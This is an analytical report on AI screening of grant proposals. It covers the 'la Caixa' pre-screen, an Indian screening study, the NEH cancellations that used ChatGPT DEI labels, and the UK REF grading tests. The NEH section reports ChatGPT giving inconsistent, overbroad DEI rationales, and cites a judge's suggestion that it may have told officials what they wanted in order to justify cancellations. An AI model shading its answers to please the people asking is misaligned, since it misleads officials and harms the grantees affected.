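The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona uses algorithms before any expert has read the proposals, whereas the Swiss model processes the votes of people who have already read and discussed them. The foundation is a private charity, one of the largest in southern Europe. Since 2023, it has rejected proposals without full review when three language models flagged them and two human reviewers agreed.

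The "la Caixa" Foundation uses an AI pre-screening system in CaixaResearch Health, a yearly competition for biomedical research in Spain and Portugal. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, who work for the foundation and its contractors, describe its use in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (2024). A single institution can win up to €500,000 over three years, and a consortium up to €1 million. About one applicant in 20 succeeds. Normally, three outside experts score each proposal from 1 to 8. The foundation then invites about 80 teams to interviews, where panels choose the winners.

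The experts had complained of receiving too many immature proposals. Inés Bouzón-Arnáiz of the foundation told *Nature* that good reviewers are hard to find and decline to review if the workload is too heavy, according to the extracts in Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

### How three models flag a proposal

The foundation took models already trained on large amounts of biomedical text and trained them further on the full text of proposals from earlier rounds and the scores the outside experts had given them. The models classify proposals without generating text, unlike GPT-4 in the MIT Solve trial. Science|Business nevertheless described the tool as generative AI.

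Each model sorts new proposals into three classes by the score they would probably receive. In 2023, the bottom class covered scores below 5.54, the middle class 5.54 to 6.19, and the top class anything higher. The middle class is so narrow that if one of three experts had scored a proposal two points higher, raising its average by 0.67, it could have moved from the bottom class to the top. The classes the models learn from therefore depend partly on who happened to review each proposal.

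The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. In 2022, at least one model did so for 216 proposals, at least two for 160 and all three for 116. Agreement among the models is a weaker safeguard than agreement among three people would be, because the models are likely to share mistakes. Two of them are versions of the same model, and all three learned from the same proposals and scores.

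The models also lack some of the information the experts had. Staff remove personal data and the section on the team's research record to reduce the risk that the models favour particular kinds of applicants, but the experts' scores partly reflect the team's abilities. A strong team with a plainly written proposal could therefore score higher with experts than the models predict.

### Charts meant to explain a flag

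To show which parts of a proposal led to a flag, the developers run the models repeatedly on altered versions of the text. They first use the whole proposal, then each section by itself, and then the whole proposal with one section removed at a time. They convert each result into what they call a quality score:

quality score = 1 − probability of belonging to the bottom class

If the probability is 0.80 for the whole text, the quality score is 0.20. If the developers remove the ethics section and the probability falls to 0.70, the score rises to 0.30, so that section was counting against the proposal.

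The developers show the results in two spider charts with one spoke per section. One compares each section's score with the average for that section across all proposals. The other compares the score for the whole text with the scores after removing each section. In a published example, the abstract, methodology and account of existing research scored well, while the work plan, ethical and social issues and contingency plans scored poorly.

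A chart like this can direct a reviewer to the work plan, but it can't show whether an unrealistic schedule or unusual wording affected the models' estimates. The models were also trained on complete proposals, so their estimates for a single section, or for a text with a section missing, may be unreliable.

Reviewers in the 2022 trial asked afterwards how individual sections affected the result, so they had probably not seen these charts. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues regard the lack of good explanations as the system's major limitation. In *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment*, Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz (2025) write that the foundation plans a project to improve the explanations and also plans to give the public access to the algorithm.

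### The "reasonable doubt" rule

The foundation sends every flagged proposal to two eligibility reviewers, who have served on its selection committees and know what kind of project usually wins. It rejects the proposal only if both agree with the flag. If either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal returns to the competition for a full review. The foundation included people at this stage partly because EU data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

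Requiring two people to agree before rejecting a proposal should reduce false rejections. If each reviewer would wrongly discard 30% of the good proposals among those flagged, and their mistakes were independent, only 9% would be discarded by both. But both reviewers see the same flag, and if it makes each of them discard 50% of the good proposals, 25% would be discarded by both, even if the reviewers never discuss a proposal. They may also have the same idea of what a typical winner looks like, which would make their mistakes coincide more often.

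The models flag proposals that resemble past failures or differ from past successes, and the foundation relies on human reviewers to keep good but unusual ones from being rejected. But it chooses those reviewers partly because they know what has succeeded before, which is another problem because they may also favor familiar proposals.

### Three rounds of flags and rescues

The foundation tested the system in 2022 by running it alongside the normal competition. All 546 eligible proposals still went through that competition, so the foundation could later see how the proposals that the new procedure would have rejected had fared. The system first affected decisions in 2023. The figures for 2025 come from Nature's report.

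| Round | Proposals | Flagged by all three models | Rescued | Rejected after the check | Share of flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, parallel run | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only | 74% |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 | 64% |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 | 62% |

The foundation again combined an algorithm with two human evaluators for the 2026 call, according to fundsforNGOs. The call drew 800 proposals and funded 32 (4%). Europa Press' *Unizar lidera un proyecto pionero que usará IA para anticipar el comportamiento* reported these results in October 2026 but does not give the number of proposals flagged or rescued.

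The reviewers rescued between a quarter and nearly two-fifths of the flagged proposals, so they were clearly not approving every flag. But one reviewer's doubt is enough to rescue a proposal, so the confirmation rate can understate how often individual reviewers agreed with the flags. In 2025, the average reviewer accepted 81% of the flags if every rescue came from a single doubter, or 62% if both reviewers doubted every rescued proposal.

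The drop from 74% to 64% could easily be chance in samples of this size. Reviewers may also have become more independent after 2022, since the foundation had discussed the trial with them and stressed that they should rescue a proposal when in doubt. Or they may have become more careful once their decisions counted, or the models may have flagged better proposals.

Pre-screening saves a modest amount of work. In 2025, two people checked each of 122 proposals, for a total of 244 checks. They removed 76 proposals, which spared the outside experts 228 reviews, three per proposal. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call the check superficial but do not report how long it takes. If it takes a quarter as long as a full review, the net saving is about 8% of the experts' work.

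### Rescued proposals and discarded winners

The human check sent 30 rescued proposals to full review in 2022 and 35 in 2023. Only one of the 65, from the 2023 round, reached the interviews, and it did not win.

The 2022 trial also found errors in the other direction. Both eligibility reviewers would have discarded two proposals that won funding in the normal competition. All three models had flagged one of these, and none had flagged the other, which was among 13 unflagged proposals that the foundation had mixed in as a control.

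The new procedure would have wrongly rejected one proposal, the flagged winner. Newman-Griffis and colleagues count one error among 86 rejections as high accuracy. Judging by success rates in this competition, about 30 of the 546 proposals won. On that assumption, rejecting 86 at random would typically have removed four or five winners, and would have removed one or none only about 3 or 4 times in 100. The procedure therefore probably did better than random rejection, though it would have removed about 3% of the winners.

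This result is due to the models. In 2022, rejecting all 116 flagged proposals without any human check would have lost the same single winner and avoided another 30 full reviews, so the human check added work without preventing any false rejections.

This does not show that such checks are useless, because the flagged proposals included only one winner. Rescuing 30 of the 116 at random would also have missed it about three times out of four. The 65 rescues without a winner don't prove that the reviewers chose badly, either. If each rescued proposal had a 4% chance of winning, close to the average for the whole competition, there would still be about a 7% chance that none of the 65 would win.

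The foundation could use the 2022 data to compare the experts' scores for the 30 rescued proposals with those for the 86 discarded ones. Higher scores for the rescued group would show that reviewers could recognise the better proposals among those flagged, even if none was good enough to win. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report which proposals advanced but not these scores.

The two mistakes might reflect deference to the algorithm. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suggest that the reviewers may have accepted the flagged proposal's removal because agreeing with the algorithm was easier. This can't directly explain why they discarded the unflagged one. However, the reviewers apparently knew only that some proposals were unflagged, not which ones. Because the pile contained the 216 proposals flagged by at least one model and only 13 controls, they had good reason to assume that any given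 proposal was flagged, and they may have discarded the unflagged one on that assumption.

Reviewers might have discarded both proposals even if they had never heard of the algorithm, because both differed greatly from what normally succeeds in the competition. The outside experts who reviewed the flagged proposal were also divided, because some thought its impact would be too local. One winner among 13 controls is too few to show whether reviewers deferred to the algorithm or independently reached the same judgment, and the paper does not report how many of the other 12 the reviewers discarded.

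Winning is also an uncertain standard. In the 2020 round, proposals in rankings of 12 moved an average of 3.79 places between the experts' scores and the interviews. A different interview panel might have rejected both winners or chosen one of the proposals that the reviewers had rescued.

Since 2023, the foundation has had no comparable check on false rejections. It can still follow proposals that only one or two models put in the bottom class, because these go to full review. In 2023, one of them reached the interviews and none won. This suggests that rejecting these proposals too would not have excluded any winners that year, but it is not direct evidence about the 63 proposals that the foundation did reject.

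### The reviewers' complaint and the foundation's reply

After the 2022 trial, the foundation presented the results to the eligibility reviewers at a workshop. The reviewers argued that they could not approach a proposal neutrally if they knew an algorithm had already marked it for removal, and they discussed whether the foundation should withhold this information.

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues accept that people have an incentive to agree with an algorithm, because agreeing spares them from having to justify a decision. They reply that a false rejection does far more harm than a wasted review, so reviewers should save a proposal from rejection whenever they have a reasonable doubt.

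How much doubt is reasonable depends on the size of the difference. Let p be the probability that a flagged proposal would win after full review, W the cost of a wasted review and F the cost of a false rejection. Rejecting the proposal costs less on average if

p < W / (F + W)

If a false rejection is 50 times as bad as a wasted review, a reviewer should rescue a flagged proposal only if its chance of winning is above 1/51, or about 2%. In 2022, one of the 116 flagged proposals won (0.9%), so a reviewer should have accepted the flag unless her own reading raised the proposal's chance above 2%. If a false rejection is 200 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.5%. She should then have rescued every flagged proposal she knew nothing more about, which would have made the screen almost pointless. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues do not estimate the ratio, so each reviewer has to decide how much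 doubt is enough to rescue a proposal.

The ratio also depends on whose losses count. If a false rejection causes an applicant to miss out on a grant, the applicant loses the full amount. The foundation spends the money on another project, so it loses only the difference in value between the two projects, which may be small.

The foundation's reply only partly answers the complaint. Telling reviewers to rescue a proposal when in doubt may offset the flag's influence, but doesn't make their judgement independent of it. A reviewer persuaded by the flag may feel no doubt. The foundation also argues that withholding the flag would make the "reasonable doubt" question meaningless and force reviewers to do as much work as in a full review. Reviewers who can't see the flag could still answer a short question about whether a proposal deserves full review. But the foundation would have to add many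 unflagged proposals to make it hard to guess which ones were flagged, and reviewing them would use up much of the time the screen saves.

The reviewers also objected to other aspects of the models. They asked what criteria the models use, and learned that the models use none and rely only on statistical similarities to past proposals. They worried that models trained on the scores of a small group would copy that group's biases, perhaps including bias against people writing in a second language. The foundation had checked its past decisions for effects of gender and geography and found no systematic bias. It also said it was trying to vary its experts more.

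Many reviewers doubted that the system was worth the money for so few rejections, and some suggested a lottery among all proposals that pass the initial screening. The foundation decided against a lottery because about 30% of the proposals reaching the outside experts were still immature, and because it considers the interviews essential.

### After a rejection

In 2024, Carbonell Cortés and colleagues reported that applicants could not contest a rejection confirmed by the eligibility reviewers, and called for an appeal procedure because the check is brief and the reviewers have an incentive to agree with the algorithm. Before the decision, the foundation tells applicants about the screen and lets them opt out, according to Newman-Griffis and colleagues.

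According to its *caixaresearch health call* page for 2027, the "la Caixa" Foundation also bars anyone who led a proposal rejected on content grounds in 2026 from leading another in 2027. Leaders of proposals that scored below 5.50 in full review face the same ban, so the rule for rejected proposals makes little difference to applicants whose proposals would have scored that low anyway. But if the foundation wrongly rejects a good proposal, its leader loses two chances to lead a project instead of one.

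Mistakes can also influence later versions of the models, which the foundation retrains every year. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect to add proposals rejected by the screen to the training data as examples of the bottom class, even though no outside expert has scored them. If two reviewers wrongly confirm a flag on an unusual proposal, the models may learn to flag similar ones. Newman-Griffis and colleagues describe the system as evaluating itself, because every confirmed rejection counts as a "win". By that measure, the system would look perfect if reviewers agreed with every flag.

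The "la Caixa" Foundation does not screen all its competitions this way. Its guide to a separate call, HealthCare Research, describes an eligibility check by staff and no algorithmic screening. Its innovation programme could not train comparable models because it had too few past proposals and the format and criteria had changed too often. A public funder that often revises its calls would face the same difficulty.

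### A keyword rule and a language model in India

The closest published test at a public funder comes from India. In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) applied two screening methods to 959 proposals that a committee had already sorted for a national funding programme, so the test did not affect any proposal's outcome. Two of the five authors work at India's Department of Science and Technology, which has begun exploring such tools.

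The committee had selected 323 proposals for peer review and rejected 636. The study does not follow those 323 any further, so a false rejection here means rejecting a proposal that the committee had chosen for review, whereas in the Spanish trial it meant rejecting one that won funding.

Both methods used only the proposals' stated objectives. One was a list of keywords that people had drawn up to reflect the programme's preference for policy-oriented over technology-oriented research. A fixed rule included or excluded each proposal according to the keywords it matched. Nagarajappa and colleagues call this method TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", after a common way of weighting words:

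weight of a word = frequency in the proposal × log(number of proposals / number of proposals containing the word)

This gives little weight to words that appear in almost every text. But according to the paper, the keyword matches determined the decisions, and the weights were used to represent and explore the texts.

In the other method, the researchers prompted a language model for a yes-or-no answer on whether a proposal's objectives fitted the programme's themes. They also added fixed rules that excluded proposals containing certain out-of-scope phrases, to make the filter stricter.

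| Result | Keyword rule | Language model with exclusion rules |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals removed | 589 | 715 |
| False rejections, out of 323 | 68 (21%) | 175 (54%) |
| Unwanted proposals kept, out of 636 | 115 | 96 |
| Decisions matching the committee's | 81% | 72% |

The language model matched the committee's decisions 72% of the time, only six percentage points above the 66% that rejecting every proposal would have achieved. The keyword rule caused 68 false rejections, while a lottery removing the same number of proposals would have caused about 198. The language model caused 175, compared with about 241 for an equivalent lottery. Both methods therefore reflected the committee's preferences better than a lottery would have, the keyword rule by a much wider margin.

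The language model's strictness explains only part of its poor result. If a filter is stricter, more of the proposals it keeps should be ones the committee wanted, but the share was only 61% for the language model, compared with 69% for the keyword rule.

The evidence is too narrow to support Nagarajappa and colleagues' interpretation of the result as a structural risk of strict screening based on meaning. They tested one unnamed model, and the paper does not separate the model's own rejections from those caused by the exclusion phrases. It also does not mention setting aside proposals to test the keyword list. If the researchers adjusted the list after seeing how it performed on these 959 proposals, it would probably do worse on new ones. The study does show that funders can't assume a language model will beat a simple keyword list, and that they should count false rejections before using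 either.

The committee's decisions are also an imperfect standard for judging the machine. Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that officials in India often screen proposals under severe time pressure and rely on rules of thumb. If this committee did the same, it may have made mistakes that were counted as the machine's errors.

The study of the Indian programme only compared the machine's output with past decisions, so nobody checked its rejections. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, reviewers check about a fifth of the proposals. A similar check in the Indian programme would cover 61% of proposals with the keyword rule and 75% with the language model, so the screen would save far less work there.

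Reviewers would also have to be much better at finding good proposals. To limit false rejections to 5% of the 323 selected proposals, they would need to find at least 52 of the 68 that the keyword rule wrongly removed, or 159 of the 175 that the language model wrongly removed. The Spanish results give no reason to expect reviewers to find that many from a brief reading.

If proposals were removed only when the two methods agreed, as the Spanish system requires of its models, removals would fall to 495. False rejections might also fall below 68, but Nagarajappa and colleagues do not report how many of those 495 proposals the committee had selected.

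One advantage of the keyword rule is that a person checking its decisions can see exactly which words led to a rejection. She can notice, for instance, that a proposal on drug regulation is about policy even though it never uses a word on the list. Applicants who learned the list could also exploit the rule by adding the right words to an unsuitable proposal. That would mostly waste reviewers' time, while honest applicants who used different words would still depend on someone reading their proposals.

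## ChatGPT and the cancelled humanities grants in the United States

In the Indian study, researchers asked a language model a yes-or-no question about each proposal, and the answers affected nobody. In spring 2025, an official in Washington asked ChatGPT a similar question about grants already awarded by the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US federal agency that funds research, teaching and public programmes in subjects such as history and philosophy. The official added the answers to lists of grants to cancel. In the first days of April, the government ended more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million.

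Grantees and scholarly associations sued, and the court joined their cases as American Council of Learned Societies v. NEH. Judge McMahon ruled for them on 7 May 2026 in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. She decided the case without a trial because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered. Her account draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn pretrial testimony. She is scathing about the government's conduct, but the government admitted many of the facts about the spreadsheets and the question put to ChatGPT.

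### From staff ratings to termination notices

An NEH proposal normally goes through a peer-review panel, a staff recommendation and a council of private citizens before the agency's chair decides. Adam Wolfson, who had worked at the agency for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of terminated grants. In the examples he remembered, the grantee had broken the grant's terms.

In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and "environmental justice", as far as the law allowed, and to stop funding "gender ideology". NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since President Biden took office in January 2021 and rated each grant's connection with these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Michael McDonald, the acting chair, testified that the ratings were meant to identify grants for possible termination,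 but they did not end any by themselves.

On 12 March, the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office Trump had created within the Executive Office of the President. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had administered grants or judged humanities projects before joining the administration. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and had sorted grants under headings that included "Craziest Grants". The same day, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years. About $322 million of the grant money was still unpaid, and he wrote that it could "presumably be clawed back".

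The agency sent the two men its staff ratings the next day. Fox then looked for further grants to cancel among those staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted short descriptions from the spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No", give a brief explanation, and be under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications or the material NEH staff had produced when reviewing them.

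Fox copied the answers into spreadsheets that also contained the staff ratings. One column recorded whether a grant was DEI, and another, headed "DEI Rationale", contained the explanation. McDonald received the resulting lists but did not know that ChatGPT had produced the rationales.

On 31 March, Fox told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. McDonald replied on 1 April that DOGE should let a project continue where a rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. But he added that "it's your decision", and the two officials rejected his recommendation.

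Fox sent most of the notices on 2 April from an email account outside the NEH, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. The reasons stated in one version of the notice include the President's agenda and the government's fiscal priorities, but that version does not mention DEI or ChatGPT. A grantee who received it could not have known that a language model had been involved, and so could not have pointed out a mistake in the model's answer.

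McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider". The Free Speech Center's encyclopedia entry, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), also attributes the cancellations to him. McMahon rejected this account. McDonald had conceded the decision to DOGE in writing, and when lawyers questioned him, he could not explain the criteria DOGE had used to keep some grants and cancel others.

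### What ChatGPT flagged

ChatGPT answered "Yes" for many projects about minorities and women, and also for some with no apparent connection to DEI.

| Grant | Reason in ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| Documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction | The event affected Black civil rights |
| Discussions about Chinese American veterans | They recognise the veterans' contributions |
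| Recovery of ancient writings attributed to Moses | They give insight into Jewish thought |
| Edition of surviving inscribed laws from classical Rome | It contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
| History of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes | The industry influenced municipal officials |
| Digitisation of Boston Pops concert broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares valuable cultural heritage |

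The answers were also inconsistent. ChatGPT flagged the discussions about Chinese American veterans but answered "No" for a reading programme for veterans and others in West Texas because it "focuses on veterans".

The government marked 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI. McMahon does not say how many of these marks came from staff ratings and how many from ChatGPT, or how often ChatGPT answered "Yes" about a grant that staff had rated "not applicable". She describes the ChatGPT review as a search among the "not applicable" grants, but the spreadsheet range she cites for it covers 1,162 rows. Either staff had found no connection with DEI in most of the portfolio, or Fox also asked ChatGPT about grants that staff had rated low, medium or high.

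McDonald is on record disagreeing with ChatGPT about at least three projects. ChatGPT flagged a project to digitise African-American newspapers from California for preserving "underrepresented voices", but McDonald testified that he saw no DEI in it. He also disagreed with ChatGPT about a project to digitise books with movable paper flaps, which it had flagged for promoting inclusivity in digitisation. He disagreed with both ChatGPT and Fox about the Colfax documentary, which Fox testified was DEI because it focused on a single race.

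The officials also cancelled grants without a "Yes" for DEI. Roughly 420 of the about 1,477 grants on DOGE's cancellation lists had no DEI mark, or about 340 if the true number of terminations was closer to 1,400. Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh made clear over time that they also wanted to end grants that merely did not fit the new administration's priorities. McDonald described the aim as "a clean slate". Shortly before the terminations, DOGE added more grants that staff had rated "not applicable", including a Holocaust education programme at a Catholic university that McDonald considered neither DEI nor wasteful.

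Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list of grants to keep. If so, all 40 came from the grants without a DEI mark, and DOGE cancelled about 90% of the unmarked grants and all of the marked ones. If the officials had treated the 1,057 marked grants like the unmarked ones, roughly a hundred of them might have survived.

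This estimate is crude, because the two groups contained different kinds of projects and the officials' aims seem to have widened over time. But it suggests that ChatGPT had less influence on which grants ended than its place in the process implies. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *May 13, 2026 Advocacy Update* (2026), DOGE employees used ChatGPT to override scholarly review. They did override it, but they would probably have cancelled most of the same grants without ChatGPT.

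### Misled by the machine, or looking for a reason

This resembles automation bias, in which people follow an automated system's wrong output or stop checking it. According to McMahon, the two officials copied the rationales without any meaningful review. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

But automation bias is a mistake made by someone who is trying to get the right answer. An official who has already decided what to do and uses the tool to find a reason is not misled by a wrong output, because he would have acted the same way without it. A warning that machines make mistakes could help someone who is trying to get the right answer, but not this official.

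The depositions mostly support the second explanation. Fox testified that he reviewed the "not applicable" grants to find more that he could put "on the road to termination", and that he used ChatGPT "to highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI. So he was checking for grants that staff had wrongly cleared. McMahon describes no search for grants that staff had wrongly rated as DEI.

The officials' response to McDonald's objection is stronger evidence that they were following their own view rather than ChatGPT's. People misled by a machine should be willing to reconsider when someone more knowledgeable points out that its reasons are poor. McDonald did this before most of the notices went out, and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. They may have considered his definition of DEI too narrow, but that too would have been their own view.

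Automation bias may still explain some individual cases. Fox's keywords would hardly have flagged the Roman laws or the Boston Pops recordings as DEI, so ChatGPT probably supplied reasons that nobody at DOGE would have thought of. A careful reader could have seen that these answers made little sense. The officials were also in a hurry, which may have made them check less. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their grants, and Cavanaugh testified that DOGE generally tried to act fast so that government employees could not stall.

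Fox's testimony is limited evidence of what he thought at the time. He agreed with the ChatGPT rationales that lawyers showed him, but he may have been defending decisions for which he was being sued. It is also possible that his own idea of DEI was as broad as the one in the rationales.

It is also unclear why ChatGPT answered "Yes" so readily. McMahon suggests that it may have inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants, and provided them. She cites no experiment that tested this. The wording of the question alone could account for many of the answers, because "relate at all" includes even slight connections and an undefined term can cover almost anything. A project to digitise African-American newspapers relates to diversity in some sense, so "Yes" was arguably correct, although the question was badly worded. The wording does not explain the answer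 about Roman law so easily. Someone could test these explanations by asking ChatGPT about the same descriptions again with a definition of DEI, or by asking it whether each grant should continue.

Unlike most of the MIT Solve screeners, McDonald found some of the written rationales unconvincing. He knew the subject and had a reason to look for mistakes, and the rationales made some of them easier to see than a bare "Yes" would have. But this was of little use because he could not, in practice, overrule the people who had adopted the rationales. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, one reviewer's doubt is enough to return a flagged proposal to the competition, whereas McDonald's doubts saved no grants, even though he headed the agency.

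McDonald accepted the outcome in deference to two people who claimed to have White House backing. He was not deferring to an algorithm either, since he did not know that ChatGPT had been used, and he testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for the purpose.

Although the case involved real decisions at a public funder, it provides little evidence about how expert reviewers respond to a machine score, because the people who used the output were not experts and were choosing grants to cancel rather than judging scholarly merit. It is better evidence that a signature on a decision does not prove that the signatory made it. Staff had rated the grants, two officials had compiled the lists and the acting chair's name was on the notices, so the process could have looked like three stages of human review.

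### The "context" defence

The government argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to "bring out the context" in which a grant might relate to DEI. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". On this view, any sorting by viewpoint came from ChatGPT rather than the government.

McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers as its own. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and compared the defence to that of lawyers who blame AI for invented cases in their briefs. In her view, the government is as responsible under the Constitution for AI-generated classifications it adopts in an official action as for those it makes itself.

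The government's defence would have been stronger if it had shown that someone weighed the answers and sometimes rejected them. It would still have had to explain the grounds for people's final decision. Fox testified that he agreed with several rationales that McMahon found discriminatory, so a more independent human decision on the same grounds would not have helped.

The government was also slow to disclose how it had chosen which grants to cancel. It first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, none of which mentioned keyword searches or generative AI. McMahon ordered it to add what was missing, and it produced about 3,700 more. The plaintiffs asked her to penalise the government for losing messages that officials had exchanged on Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically. She refused, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had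 not shown that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the case.

### Unlawful with or without ChatGPT

McMahon found the terminations unlawful on three grounds, none of which depends on whether ChatGPT classified the grants correctly.

The first was freedom of speech. The government may choose its own message, but McMahon held that NEH grants support the expression of private scholars and institutions. Officials could not withdraw such grants because they disliked the viewpoint they saw in a project, or because they associated it with the previous administration. The government argued that it need not subsidise every kind of speech. McMahon answered that Congress had set no such limit for the NEH and had told it to support work reflecting the diversity of American culture.

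The second ground was equal protection, under which the government needs very strong reasons to treat people differently by race or religion. ChatGPT's answers were important evidence. McMahon found that in hundreds of them, the only reason for the DEI label was that the project concerned a particular race, gender or other protected trait. Fox testified that he had done nothing to prevent racial discrimination in the way ChatGPT applied the term. But the evidence also included his keyword list, which he had drawn up without ChatGPT.

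The third was that DOGE had no legal power to make the decision. Congress had given authority over NEH grants to the chair, and the government's lawyers had told the Supreme Court that DOGE was purely advisory. DOGE would have lacked this power even if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application in full.

McMahon wrote that it "did not matter" whether the DEI label was correct, because the officials had acted on it either way, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would not have made the terminations lawful. She did not hold that a funder may never use AI to review grants, or say how much human checking would be enough. The plaintiffs had also argued that ending grants in bulk without considering each one was arbitrary. Deciding that claim might have led to a ruling on the quality of the review, but McMahon left it undecided because recent Supreme Court orders had made it unclear whether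 her court could hear it, and the plaintiffs could get the same relief on the other grounds.

Her findings about why the grants were cancelled are not entirely consistent. She writes that the 1,057 grants ended because of their DEI label "and that basis alone", but also that DOGE uniformly flagged grants because they dated from the Biden years. She considered both grounds unlawful, so she did not need to separate them. The difference affects how much ChatGPT's answers mattered, since a grant already marked for cancellation because of its date could be cancelled without a "Yes" from ChatGPT.

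### The order and the unpaid money

McMahon declared the terminations void and permanently barred the government from enforcing them. She ordered it to rescind the notices, to inform every affected grantee of the ruling, and not to spend the money elsewhere on the basis of the terminations. She also barred it from ending the same grants again on similar grounds. The order covers the associations that sued and a class of other grantees whose awards dated from 20 January 2021 or later. A separate case in Oregon concerned grants to state humanities councils.

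But she did not order the government to pay anyone. William Goldstein, one of the plaintiffs, had received $50,000 of a $60,000 grant for a biography of the playwright and AIDS activist Larry Kramer. The ruling cancels the notice that ended his grant but doesn't decide whether the government owes him the remaining $10,000. Grantees who want a court to order payment may have to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the federal government.

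As of 7 May 2026, a trial court's judgment still allowed the NEH to administer the grants under their terms and to end a grant on lawful grounds specific to that grant. The government could appeal the judgment.

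## British tests of machine scores for papers and grant applications

British researchers have compared machine scores with the judgments of experts who had assessed the same papers or grant applications without seeing the scores. Unlike ChatGPT's answers at the NEH, the scores did not affect anyone's funding. The comparisons show how closely the scores match the experts' judgments, but not how experts respond when they see a score.

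### Grades for published papers

More than a thousand experts spent about a year grading research for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF), which helps determine how much block funding British universities receive. They gave each journal article up to four stars. An article with two stars or fewer earns its university nothing, and a four-star article earns four times as much as a three-star one.

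The four public bodies that run the REF wanted to know whether software could take over some of the grading. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?*, used the provisional grades of 148,977 articles to build and test models that predict such grades. The models used 1,000 pieces of information about each article, including its citations, journal, authors' record, and words and phrases from its title and abstract, but not its full text.

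Predictions worked best for articles from 2014 to 2018, which had had time to gather citations. The team's companion paper, *Predicting article quality scores with machine learning* (2022), covers 84,966 of these articles. The researchers merged the grades into three groups, trained models on half of the articles in each field and tested them on the other half. The share of articles that the best model for each field put in the right group ranged from 46% in education to 72% in chemistry and economics.

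A model that always gave the most common grade would also often be right, so the team calculated how far each model improved on that:

accuracy above baseline = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

In the best case, the machine scores were 72% accurate, which was 42% of the way from the baseline to perfect accuracy. The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common grade for an article, which works out to about 52%.

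| Field | Articles | Correlation between predicted and actual grades | Team's rating of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 7,274 | 0.56 | High |
| Economics | 1,083 | 0.51 | High |
| Physics | 3,617 | 0.47 | High |
| Business and management | 7,535 | 0.35 | Medium |
| Engineering | 12,511 | 0.27 | Medium |
| Education | 2,081 | 0.26 | Low |
| History | 583 | 0.14 | Low |
| Law | 1,166 | 0.10 | Low |
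| Art and design | 665 | 0.03 | Low |

The team rated accuracy as high in seven of the 34 fields. It judged that the predictions probably had no value in 18 others, including all the arts and humanities.

The REF's rules let assessors consult citation data in all seven high-accuracy fields. Citations were also among the models' inputs, so models and assessors may have agreed partly because both had used the same numbers, as in the Italian tests. Shared data can't be the whole explanation, because assessors in psychology could consult citations too and the predictions there were weaker. Citations may also be a better guide to quality in some fields than in others.

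Funding depends on a university's overall results, and errors in single grades might cancel out. Universities' predicted and actual average grades had a correlation of about 0.9 in clinical medicine and only 0.66 in mathematics. The correlation for total scores in clinical medicine was 0.998, but totals depend heavily on how many articles a university submits. If panels had graded about two-thirds of the articles and left the rest to the models, some small submissions would have gained or lost up to 8% of their score. Universities with high grades would have tended to lose, because a mistake about a four-star article can only lower its grade.

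The researchers got better results by using the model's uncertainty to decide which articles people should grade. Panel members would first grade a tenth of the articles, then repeatedly grade those with the least certain predictions until the model could predict the remaining grades with 85% accuracy. The method reached that target in seven fields, and the panels would have had 3,688 fewer articles to grade, about 2.7% of the total.

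The 85% target was a rough estimate of human accuracy. When a panel separately graded copies of the same article submitted by different authors, the grades matched about 86% of the time. But the model reached 85% only on the articles that were easiest for it to grade, and people would probably agree more often than usual on those too. Different panels agreed much less often, giving an article submitted in two fields the same grade only about 54% of the time.

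The savings would have been small. Thelwall and colleagues suggest, in what they call "a wild estimate", that each percentage point of articles graded by a model would save £160,000 of experts' time, and that running the system might cost £200,000. On those figures, using a model to grade the 3,688 articles would have saved about £230,000 after running costs. Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* puts the cost of the 2021 exercise at £471 million.

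### What panel members wanted

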